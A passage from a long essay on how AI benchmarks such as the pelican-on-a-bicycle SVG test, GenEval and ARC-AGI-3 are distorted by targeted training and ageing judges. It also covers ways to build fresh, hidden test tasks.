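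The researchers also looked at how the drawings changed during training. After 30 steps, the model built a motorcycle from four parts, and after 900 it used eight and placed them accurately. It used the same few basic shapes throughout, but started adding details nobody had requested, such as sprinkles on a cake. The fish, scarves and sailor hats in recent pelican drawings are similar details, though other kinds of training could produce them too.

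The choice of scoring model also affected the colours in the drawings. The trained model tended to use plain reds and blues when scored by CLIP, an older model, and muted colours when scored by SigLIP. A lab that trains this way may therefore give its models a recognisable style unrelated to their ability.

This type of training doesn't require a large lab. Surya Narreddi used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3.5 35B to paint watercolour-style pictures in code, as Willison noted in August 2026. Willison then asked Claude Fable 5 for a watercolour of a pelican on a bicycle, and it produced a pleasantly blotchy one. A good picture in code can come from special training or from a strong general model, and it may not be possible to tell which from the picture.

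### Does practice at drawing improve anything else?

Training models to draw SVGs would do less harm to the pelican test if it also made them better at solving other problems, because better drawings would then reflect better general ability. So far there is evidence that this training transfers to closely related tasks, but little reason to expect it to transfer much further.

Even within drawing, Chen and colleagues' training improved some skills more than others. The trained Qwen model passed DeepSeek-R1 on colour but stayed 20 points behind on the total count. One plausible reason is that SigLIP detects a wrong colour more easily than a missing banana. If so, training improved what the reward measured more than what a person would have wanted.

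The trained model also gained little from verbal reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained one version to explain its plan before drawing and another to write the SVG directly, and the two scored almost the same. The researchers suggest that writing the code is itself a form of planning. But two leading models of 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Fable 5.1, drew much better when they thought for longer. Their pelicans may therefore still reflect some general skill at planning, which the small model's drawings don't.

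The evidence is better for transfer between drawing and reading drawings. *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (2024) treated reading graphics code as a test of reasoning, since the model has to work out what the code depicts. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested whether the two skills help each other, using 359,000 pairs of SVG files and matching pictures. The models it tested were of a type that can produce images directly as well as text. One version learned to turn pictures into SVG code, another learned the reverse, and a third learned both.

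The version trained in both directions did better in each than the version that specialised in that direction. It was also better at answering questions about how an SVG file would look, given only the code. This is real transfer, because answering questions is a different task from producing pictures. But all the tasks involve SVG and its appearance, so the result doesn't show whether the model got better at crosswords or finding bugs.

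On *VCode*'s picture-redrawing task, a model specialised in SVG did poorly, while the general models with the strongest reasoning did best. The specialised model's practice didn't carry over fully even to another kind of SVG drawing.

*MentalThink* (2026) tries to make drawing useful for other problems by having a model sketch spatial problems in SVG as it reasons about them, much as a person might sketch the layout of a room. The researchers had Gemini 3 write examples of such reasoning for 50,000 questions from two collections of spatial problems, MindCube and VSIBench, then trained another model on these examples.

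Any improvement on those two collections would be hard to interpret on its own, because the model has practised questions of the same kind. To credit the sketching, researchers would have to compare the model with one trained on the same questions without SVG. Even a clear success would show only that drawing is a useful tool for spatial reasoning. It would not establish that practice at drawing pelicans makes a model better at such reasoning.

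Chen and colleagues leave the broader question for future research, but their set-up could be used to test it. Researchers could give unfamiliar problems in programming, mathematics and planning to the Qwen model from before and after its drawing training. A third copy, trained for equally long on something unrelated, would show how much of any improvement came from extra training in general. If the version trained on drawing scored higher than both others, a good pelican drawing would be better evidence of general ability than the critics think.

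### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task, so they propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them. They support this with an analogy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage there. The organisers let everyone train this way instead of banning it, and it became a normal way to prepare.

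In the researchers' experiments on general knowledge and school mathematics, this practice closed the gap between older and newer models. It also moved the 56 models by an average of 7.7 places in the mathematics rankings, and one moved by 21. Before the practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and Pythia, an older family of research models. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for the computing power used to train them. The researchers estimate that unequal practice had made progress since late 2023, relative to computing power, look about six times as large as it was.

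The practice material doesn't have to resemble the test closely. Multiple-choice practice meant for the general knowledge test also removed the newer models' advantage on two other tests, once those were put in multiple-choice form. This suggests that a tester could have every model practise drawing from thousands of ordinary captions that don't mention pelicans or bicycles.

Choosing the training material is still difficult. Wang and Heckel trained copies of one small model on 1,000 examples each, using a different mathematics collection for each copy, and the copies' accuracy on the same test differed by over 16 percentage points. With their method, which trains the model on the test questions and rewards its most common answer, accuracy varied by less than one point. When they trained on half the questions and tested on the other half, the results were almost the same, so the models hadn't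 simply adapted to particular questions.

That reward wouldn't work for drawing, because there is no most common answer among a hundred drawings of a pelican. A tester could instead use a picture-matching reward like Chen and colleagues', though models that happened to draw in styles the scoring model rates highly would have an advantage.

Equal practice might also improve the labs' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses benchmarks as a game between developers who can train for the test. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer could always do better by changing only its own strategy. If the tester tunes every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the models rank in order of their underlying quality.

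Testing models after equal practice measures their potential, but Zhang and colleagues accept that testing them as they are is still useful for judging which are ready to use. Someone who needs an icon today wants a model that already draws well, however well another might draw after training.

Chen and colleagues trained a small, weak model to draw, and it passed DeepSeek-R1, which hadn't had the same training. Testing whether drawing still reflects general ability would also require giving DeepSeek-R1 that training, which is possible because anyone can download the model. If DeepSeek-R1 regained a clear lead, drawing would still be a sign of general ability among equally trained models, and the pelican test's main flaw would be unequal training. If the small model kept up, that would suggest that drawing in code depends less on general ability than people inferred from the early pelicans.

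## How fixed prompt sets for text-to-image models aged

Nobody outside the labs knows how much any model was trained to draw pelicans. The effects of training on a test are better documented for text-to-image models, which produce pixels instead of code. Researchers have openly trained these models on popular fixed tests and published the scores from before and after. Others have paid people to check whether the scores were still meaningful.

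### How GenEval works

GenEval, the best-studied of these tests, came out in 2023 and became a standard measure for new image models. Its 553 prompts follow six templates.

| Category | Example | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | a photo of a bench | the object |
| Two objects | a photo of a bench and a bear | both objects |
| Counting | a photo of four giraffes | the number, from two to four |
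| Colour | a photo of a white bench | the object's colour |
| Position | a photo of a bench left of a bear | left, right, above or under |
| Colour attribution | a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign | each object's own colour |

Software scores the pictures. An object detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, identifies and outlines the objects in each picture. To check colour, the software masks the background and uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, to pick the colour that best fits the object. To check position, it compares the coordinates of the two objects' outlines.

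*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes some weaknesses in GenEval's scoring software. Background showing through holes in an object can spoil the colour reading. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail because the two outlines overlap too much. Even so, when GenEval came out, the software agreed with people on 83% of pictures, and on 91% of those where the people agreed with each other.

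### How the judge fell behind

Kamath and colleagues use the term *benchmark drift* for the growing gap between a test's automatic scores and human judgment when the models change but the automatic judge stays the same. To measure it, they collected GenEval pictures from eight models released between 2022 and 2025. For each picture, three people judged whether it matched the prompt, and the majority view counted. A separate question about image quality helped them keep quality apart from whether the picture matched. The study collected more than 23,000 annotations.

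| Model | Score from GenEval's software | Score from people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The software's score was within about 3 points of the human score for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. As a result, the software ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first.

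One cause is the outdated detector. COCO's photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel drew a dining table that didn't look like this, the detector labelled it a bench, so the software marked the picture as incorrect.

The other cause is that the prompts had become too easy. Many recent systems first have a language model expand a short prompt into a detailed one. With this rewriting, people passed at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the four best models (Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image). The software's scores for the same models ranged from 79.6% to 87.2%. A developer who looked only at those scores would have seen plenty of room for improvement when hardly any was left, and could have spent months tuning a model to the detector.

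These two causes can make a fixed test with an automatic judge unreliable even if no lab trains on it.

### Harder prompts and smaller questions

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, also built from templates. They use 40 objects, half from outside COCO, and add materials, patterns, verbs such as "chasing", and counts up to seven. Kamath and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty by its number of *atoms*, which are objects, attributes, relations and counts. "Two metal toys" has three. The hardest prompts have ten, as in "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

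People judged a sample of the new pictures atom by atom. The best model, Qwen-Image with rewriting, got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts, because a prompt counts as right only if every atom in it is right. A model that got each atom right 85% of the time, independently, would get a three-atom prompt entirely right about 61% of the time and a ten-atom prompt about 20% of the time. The leading models did worse than that on the hardest prompts, scoring close to zero.

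The researchers also replaced the detector with Soft-TIFA, which gives one question per atom to a model that can answer questions about pictures. Soft-TIFA records the probability p that the model assigns to each correct answer, then averages these probabilities in two ways.

```
atom-level score   = (p1 + p2 + ... + pn) / n
prompt-level score = (p1 × p2 × ... × pn)^(1/n)
```

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the atom-level score is 0.63 and the prompt-level score is 0.43, so one clear mistake lowers the prompt-level score more. The prompt-level score was higher for a picture that people had passed than for one they had failed 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for an established method that uses a single question about the whole prompt.

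Kamath and colleagues tested how quickly such judges age by running both methods with three generations of the question-answering model, from August 2024 to September 2025. With the single question, each generation's judgments matched people's well for image models older than itself and less well for newer ones. With one question per atom, the decline was smaller, though the researchers accept that it might grow over a longer period. Soft-TIFA gives partial credit, so it scores images higher than people do (44.6% for Gemini, compared with 31.0%). It is therefore better for ranking models than for estimating how often they succeed.

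### Training on the test and its judge

GenEval's templates also appeared in training data. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (Xie, Darrell and colleagues, 2025) found about 7,000 examples that nearly duplicated them in BLIP3o-60k, a public training set made with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model scored 84.95% on GenEval when trained on the full set and 80.88% when trained without those examples. Its score on DPG-Bench, another test of image models, stayed the same to within a tenth of a point. The near-duplicates therefore added about 4 points to the GenEval score, more than the 2 or 3 points by which papers usually report beating the previous best model, according to Kamath and colleagues.

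Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, went further and used GenEval's marking as the reward for reinforcement learning. The method resembles the SVG training described earlier. For counting prompts, the reward is

```
reward = 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested
```

so a picture with three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75. The training prompts came from GenEval's own scripts, but the researchers removed any that matched a test prompt, including those that only swapped the order of the objects. A search of the training data for leaked test prompts would have found nothing, though the model practised on the same templates with the same judge.

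Their model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. The team trained it with and without a penalty for differing too much from the original model, then measured image quality on DrawBench, an unrelated set of prompts. Higher is better on all the measures below.

| Measure | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
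| GenEval | 63% | 95% | 95% |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 4.93 | 5.25 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.07 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| ImageReward (human preference) | 0.87 | 0.44 | 1.03 |

Training without the penalty damaged the pictures, while training with it mostly preserved their quality and improved one preference score. The quality and preference scores are automatic and have their own flaws, but the drop in DeQA without the penalty is large. Both versions scored 95% on GenEval, so a tester who used only GenEval could not have detected the damage.

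The model had also learned skills that carried over to new prompts. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained it on 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others, and its score rose from 64% to 90%. After training with two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a broader test, its score for arranging objects in two dimensions nearly doubled, from 0.29 to 0.54. Position had been its worst category on GenEval, and 7 of every 17 training prompts covered it. Its texture score, which GenEval doesn't measure, fell from 0.73 to 0.72.

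Training on GenEval helps less as the test prompts become less like GenEval's. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports that a model trained on GenEval improved on T2I-CompBench++, where some prompts resemble the training ones, but did slightly worse on DPG-Bench, whose prompts are longer and more complex.

The clearest distortion of a ranking is in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching* (2026). Huang, Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller of two FLUX.2 models with four rewards, including the GenEval score. The table compares the trained model with the standard fast versions of both models.

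| Model | GenEval | GenEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 4B | 77% | 24% |
| FLUX.2 9B | 78% | 36% |
| FLUX.2 4B after training | 90% | 28% |

Before the training, the small and large models scored almost the same on GenEval, while the large one led by 12 points on GenEval 2. Afterwards, the small model led by 12 points on GenEval but still trailed by 8 on GenEval 2. Anyone using GenEval to choose between them would probably have picked the model that handles complicated prompts worse.

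By February 2026, top scores on GenEval could barely rise further. *PromptRL* (2026) reports 97% for a model trained on GenEval alone. Yet image models still differed widely. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 models on 1,000 new prompts. For following the prompt, they gave OpenAI's GPT Image 2 a 9.0 out of 10 and Qwen-Image a 3.0, although people had judged 92% of Qwen-Image's GenEval pictures correct.

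GenEval 2 is already ageing in the same way. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) uses 50,000 training prompts built for GenEval 2 and keeps the official 800 for testing. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-dev, without extra training, already scored at least 0.95 on 150 of the 800 prompts. Both papers date from September 2026, nine months after GenEval 2 came out, so a harder fixed set delays the problem, but perhaps not for long.

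### Prompts from social media

Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, tried replacing the fixed list with requests people were currently making of a new model. Their system, ECHO, builds a test from social media posts. They applied it to X posts about OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator.

1. The system searches for posts about the new model, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. About 32,000 of 68,000 posts survived.
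2. It follows the replies, because people often write "prompt below" and put the prompt in the next post. This added 19,000 posts.
3. A language model extracts each prompt, along with any comments on the result, and rates its quality. About 20% of the samples were good enough for a test.
4. A model that reads images works out which pictures were inputs and which were outputs, completes fill-in-the-blank prompts and extracts prompts from screenshots.
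5. A safety filter removes harmful material, and the researchers check a random selection by hand.

The resulting collection had more than 31,000 prompts. The final test uses 848 that ask for a picture from text alone and 710 that ask for changes to an existing picture. They include requests to translate a product label and to produce a receipt with a given total, which earlier tests didn't cover.

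Three model judges scored the pictures from eight systems and decided each comparison by majority vote. On the editing prompts, GPT-4o came first, followed by Google's Nano Banana, then a group of four that included Bagel, the leading open model. The relative gap between GPT-4o and Bagel was 3.2 times as large as on GEdit, an existing editing test. The systems differed less on the text-only prompts.

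The larger gap isn't necessarily more accurate. The prompts came from people excited about GPT-4o, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that users are more likely to post its successes than its failures. A test made from one model's successes will favour that model. The 3.2 figure is also based on two different scoring methods, so part of the difference may come from the scoring.

The judges also agreed poorly with experts. Five experts ranked the eight systems' pictures for 200 prompts, and the judge that agreed with them best had a Kendall's tau of only 0.117, which means it ordered about 56% of pairs the same way they did. The experts agreed only moderately with each other. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts, so the overall ranking could still be right, but a shared preference for one model's style would not.

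ECHO's best feature may be the complaints it collects. Users had noticed that GPT-4o gave pictures a yellow tint and changed people's faces. ECHO measured both problems and found that GPT-4o shifted colours more than any other system. A fixed set written before the model came out would probably not have included a test for yellow tint.

The prompts are fresh for GPT-4o because people wrote them after its release. Later models may have trained on the same posts, so Ge and colleagues intend the system to be rerun for each important new model.

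### A model that writes the prompts

*Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (2025) describes MT2IE, in which a model that handles both text and pictures writes a prompt, scores the picture the image model draws from it, and then writes another prompt. In an adaptive version, the next prompt depends on how well the image model has done so far.

Using 20 prompts, MT2IE ranked image models in much the same order as GenAI-Bench, a fixed test with 1,600 prompts. The two rankings agreed on the order of about 93% of model pairs (Kendall's tau of 0.857). GenAI-Bench's ranking also came from an automatic score, so this result doesn't show agreement with people. In a separate comparison, MT2IE's scores for individual pictures agreed with human ratings better than earlier automatic scores did.

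An endless supply of prompts makes it pointless to memorise any of them, but the judge can still fall behind the image models it scores. Kamath and colleagues argue that a good prompt must be hard for the image model and easy for the judge. If the judge can't reliably count seven flamingos, a prompt that asks for seven isn't a useful test. If a lab used the same judge for its rewards, its model could also learn to make images that the judge scores highly whether or not they are correct, even on new prompts. The adaptive version may also give two image models different prompts, which makes their scores harder to compare.

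### What carries over to drawing in code

The results on targeted training probably apply to SVG drawing too, because reinforcement learning works in nearly the same way there as it does for text-to-image models. If anything, the pelican test is easier to distort, because a lab could improve its model's pelican drawings with much narrower training than GenEval requires. To reach 95% on GenEval, a model has to handle dozens of objects and several skills, so the training is bound to teach it something general about composing pictures.

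An outdated detector is less of a problem for Willison, who looks at the drawings himself, than for studies like Castillo's, which rely on a model judge. A tester who kept the same judge for years to make scores comparable would risk the same drift as GenEval, and should have people check a sample of the judge's scores for each new generation of models. Separate questions, such as whether the bicycle has two wheels and whether each foot is on a pedal, would probably stay reliable longer than a single rating for the whole picture.

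A drawing written as code can also be checked in ways that an image made of pixels can't. GenEval needs a detector to find a bench and a bear, but an SVG file gives the position of every shape. If a model labels the parts of a bicycle it draws, a short program can check whether the frame reaches both wheel hubs. Many files have no useful labels, though, and a detector trained on photographs might not recognise a cartoon pelican.

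Prompt rewriting can matter as much as the choice of model. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a harder test of image models, GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9 on its own and 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. Nano Banana Pro, the best image model without rewriting, scored 23.9. Prompt rewriting is roughly equivalent to reasoning effort, so a tester who compares drawings should report how much of either went into each.

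None of these studies tested whether image models got better at anything besides making pictures. GenEval was meant to measure only how well a model follows a description, and targeted training distorted even that measurement. Inferring general problem solving from a drawing of a pelican requires a much larger assumption, which the image studies don't support.

With little change, ECHO could collect requests for drawings in code, such as the flower-bed plan and the crime-map icon from Hacker News. A tester should gather these requests from discussions of several models, so that the test doesn't favour a model whose admirers wrote the prompts.

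## How to produce fresh tasks and keep them unseen

A prompt can be new in its wording, its template or the kind of problem it sets. The more of these a tester changes, the less a model's training on earlier prompts helps.

| What is new | Example | Practice that still helps |
|---|---|---|
| The words | a heron riding a hovercraft | drawing animals on vehicles |
| The template | a heron and an otter carrying a hovercraft upstairs | drawing scenes in SVG |
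| The kind of problem | a heron-shaped crossword with clues about hovercraft | word puzzles and page layout |

The Hacker News reader who worried that models had learned only "X doing Y" was in effect asking for new templates. One suggested template, "X *not* doing Y", needs care because an empty canvas would satisfy "a pelican not riding a bicycle". "A pelican pushing a bicycle with a flat tyre" is a better prompt because anyone can see whether the model followed it. "X and Y doing Z" is harder to satisfy by accident, and it requires the model to fit two bodies around one object.

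Some evidence from logic questions suggests that rewording matters, though simple negation did less harm than switching to the contrapositive, which turns "if A, then B" into "if not B, then not A". *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded yes-or-no questions in 350 families. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly. It stayed consistent on 98.7% of questions put into the passive voice and 94.6% of negated ones, but on only 72.4% of contrapositives. Its answers were consistent across the whole family for 60.3% of families. This rose to 85.4% at high reasoning effort, so more reasoning removed much of the weakness.

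### Forty-eight prompts, one kind of problem

Castillo's eight animals and six vehicles make 48 prompts, but a model needs to learn only how to draw fourteen things and one way to put an animal on a vehicle. A ninth animal would add six prompts but only one more thing to learn. This suited Castillo, who wanted prompts similar to the pelican one so that he could detect training on the pelican alone, but it doesn't suit a tester who wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

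Under the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of ten pelicans with ten unrelated problems, the average score on all 48 prompts in the grid correlates with ability at 0.71. The average on just two unrelated problems, such as one pelican and one crossword, correlates more strongly, at 0.78.

### Where fresh tasks come from

The easiest way to produce fresh tasks is to combine parts at random. The tester writes a list for each slot in a template, such as animals, actions, objects and places, and a program draws one entry from each. Castillo's grid is a recent example, although he ran every combination instead of drawing at random. To prove that nobody chose the prompts to suit a model, a tester could publish the lists in advance and pick the entries using numbers from a lottery held after the model's release.

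However, combining lists creates far more prompts than things to learn. Four lists of 50 entries make 6.25 million prompts, but a lab can prepare for all of them by covering the 200 entries, and it will know what those are if the lists are public.

A program can also write a problem together with its answer, which makes scoring easy. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) turned 100 seed questions into 4,473 altered versions, for example by changing the format or adding context, and kept only versions that passed a validity check. Most versions have the same answer as the original question, so software can compare the model's number with the known one. As with Castillo's grid, the count overstates the variety, because all the versions come from the same 100 problems.

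*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) goes further by building puzzles out of a piece of common knowledge and a few operations. One puzzle begins like this:

```
yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5, ...
```

The rule is to reverse the English name of each month, keep the first three letters and add the month's number, so the next term is enu6. The most common wrong answer repeats the five groups of letters with new numbers, starting with yra6. The paper also uses the language model Qwen3-14B to calculate a puzzle's difficulty in bits. The five terms above score 100.6 bits because the model gives strings such as hcr3 a very low probability. Testers can therefore estimate difficulty before anyone takes the test, though the estimate depends on the model used.

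A generator's main weakness is that a lab can run it too. Liu and colleagues made their training prompts with GenEval's own scripts, and none of those prompts appeared in the test. A tester should keep the generator private while it is in use, and occasionally add new operations instead of just drawing new months or numbers.

Contests supply problems that someone else has already written and checked. *MathArena* (2025) gives models the problems from mathematics competitions soon after each competition, with four attempts at each problem. The competition organisers vet the problems for originality, which saves the tester a lot of work. The leaderboard puts a warning sign next to any model released after the competition, since its makers could have trained it on the problems.

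New problems can still be too easy. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. The questions were new, but labs can train on decades of earlier olympiads, and the format hardly changes. MathArena has since added formal proofs that a computer can check and research-level questions, on which GPT-5.5 scored 74%.

Some of its newer sets come from recent mathematics papers, and scores on these are also quickly approaching the maximum. The best of five models scored 66% on the March 2026 set, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Claude Opus 5 scored about 91% on June's set of 49 problems, according to LLM Reference. The June problems may have been easier, so the difference does not reliably measure progress. On a companion set for March, which seems from its name to consist of false statements, the best model scored only 37%. Changing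 what a model has to do with recent papers may therefore do more to keep a test difficult than waiting for newer papers.

Tasks can also come from people's requests on social media, which ECHO collects, or from prompts written by another model, as in MT2IE. All of these methods produce new tasks, but the tester also has to keep the tasks away from the labs until the test is over.

### Hidden prompts

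The simplest way to keep tasks unseen is to write prompts in private, use them once and publish them with the results. Before the test, the tester can post a *hash* of the prompts, a short code that a standard program calculates from the text. Nobody can read the prompts from the hash, but once the tester publishes them, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that they haven't changed. If the prompts are short, the tester needs to add a long random string before calculating the hash, or someone could guess "a heron riding a hovercraft", calculate its hash and see whether it matches.

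Publishing the tasks afterwards lets other people check the questions and scoring, but the tasks can no longer be used as fresh ones. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena Platform* provides 1,414 items with the original requests and full conversations, which are useful to researchers but also to anyone collecting training data.

If a tester keeps the prompts private for longer, others have to trust the tester. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) says private tests make it harder for developers to tune a model to the questions, but it also considers a company that both runs such tests and supplies training data. That company has a commercial interest in the labs it grades, and outsiders can't look at the questions to see whether this has affected the test.

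Private prompts also stop being entirely private the first time a tester sends them to a commercial model, because the company's servers have to process the text. Contracts and promises not to keep logs can reduce this risk. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the usual choice between sending the prompts to the company and sending the model to the tester.

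A pilot announced in August 2026 avoided this choice. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain that Google placed a Gemini Flash Lite model in a secure computing environment, along with confidential tests from outside organisations. The testers could not see the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined adds that Google could not see the responses either, which matters because a response can reveal most of a question. This arrangement would suit a government institute testing a model's knowledge of cyberattacks. A blogger with a few dollars to spend on a pelican-drawing test will probably have to use each prompt only once.

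### Five months of ARC-AGI-3

If labs can prepare for every familiar kind of question, a tester can set tasks that don't state a question. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then win. The blogger ddxgz counts 135 games, split into public, semi-private and fully private sets. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and reports that people can solve all of them.

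Going by the dates on ARC Prize's blog, the games came out on 25 March 2026. Every leading model scored below 1% at first, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On 3 September, 162 days after the games came out, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

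That score came from one of two set-ups described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies' models, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. Both sets of scores below are for the semi-private games.

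| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Keeping its earlier reasoning helped it more than thinking for longer. This setup was also cheaper, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

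The safer figure to compare with the earlier models is 62.7%, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 might also have done better with an adapter. It is still a large jump from below 1%. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

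ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what leading models can do. It did not claim that Astra was AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It pointed out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improving AI systems.

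The result may mean that Astra is much better at working out unfamiliar rules, but practice with the format may also have helped. The public games gave labs five months to practise, and a model that has learned to explore small grid-based games has an advantage in a new one even if it has never seen its rules. ARC Prize doesn't suggest that OpenAI trained on the semi-private games themselves. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because Astra still had to discover each game's rules, but the scores don't show how much it helped. Testing Astra on a different kind of puzzle with unstated rules, first revealed after its training, would help to separate the two explanations.

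In May the leading models scored under half a percent, and nothing in those scores suggested that the test would stop being useful in less than four months. Testers who wait for scores to rise before replacing a test may be too late, so they need to have the next set of tasks ready while the current ones still look impossible.

### Easy questions that some model had failed

Another approach is to look for tasks that people find easy but models still get wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with errors that people had shared on social media after new models came out. They used these to work out a list of basic skills, then wrote new questions for each skill. In one question, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter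 of each word in a neon sign.

A new question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and it had to be surprising that a leading model would fail it. The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original question and three variations. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variations change the wording, objects or layout.

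The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four attempts. The five averaged 85.8% on this score, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

The figure is bound to be lower when one wrong answer out of sixteen fails the whole family. If mistakes were scattered at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all sixteen answers right in only about 61% of families. The actual average is much higher, so the models must be dependable on most families and make repeated mistakes on a few. Those few are mostly visual, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

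The pelican test could use this design. Instead of asking for one opossum on an e-scooter, the tester would ask for four related scenes, several times each, and count how often a model got all four right. A single lucky drawing would then affect the score much less.

Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 prompts in Humanity's First Exam private and runs the test without internet access so that models can't look up the answers, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. To find new questions, it is running a public contest until 15 December for everyday tasks that models still get wrong. Google is ranking its own models against its competitors' on questions that mostly only Google can see, although a competitor's model came first.

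### The trouble with choosing tasks by failure

Choosing questions that models fail keeps a test from being too easy, but it distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each solve 80% of a large batch of problems, and their failures are unrelated. If the tester keeps only the problems that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% and the second still scores about 80%, even though they are equally able. If the second model is newer, this gap looks like progress.

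Chance adds to the problem when a model's answers vary. If all five of Kelly and colleagues' screening models get a question right 95% of the time, there is still a 64% chance of at least one error in twenty attempts. That error would qualify it as a question that models fail, even though the same models would usually get it right if they tried again. This lenient rule partly explains how a test made from failures could produce scores of 96% to 98%. The scores may also be high because newer models are better than those in the screening panel.

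Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from early 2025, used a stricter rule and rejected every question that the leading models of the time could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). This rule has the worse side effect of letting in questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that solves one correctly appears to fail.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the submitted questions have wrong answers and that models solve 70% of the sound ones. After the filter removes everything the models solved, about 15% of the remaining questions have wrong answers. If the models solve 90% of the sound questions, that share rises to about 34%, so the filter gets less reliable as the models improve. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from the actual exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference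 answers.

Testers can avoid most of this by finalizing the whole batch before any model sees it and having people check every answer. If they need to filter out easy tasks, they should use models that won't appear in the comparison. They should also keep some tasks that every model is likely to solve, because it is useful to know if a new model fails them.

### From a pelican to a walking city

Willison responded to models' improving pelican drawings by asking for something longer. In November 2026 he began requesting an animation in which Yonkers, a city just north of New York, "stands up as a big mech" and stomps around Manhattan, Queens and Brooklyn. The model has to use real map data from OpenStreetMap and the 3D graphics library three.js. He first tried it with Claude Fable 5.2 and gave it to Gemini 4 Carbon the next day.

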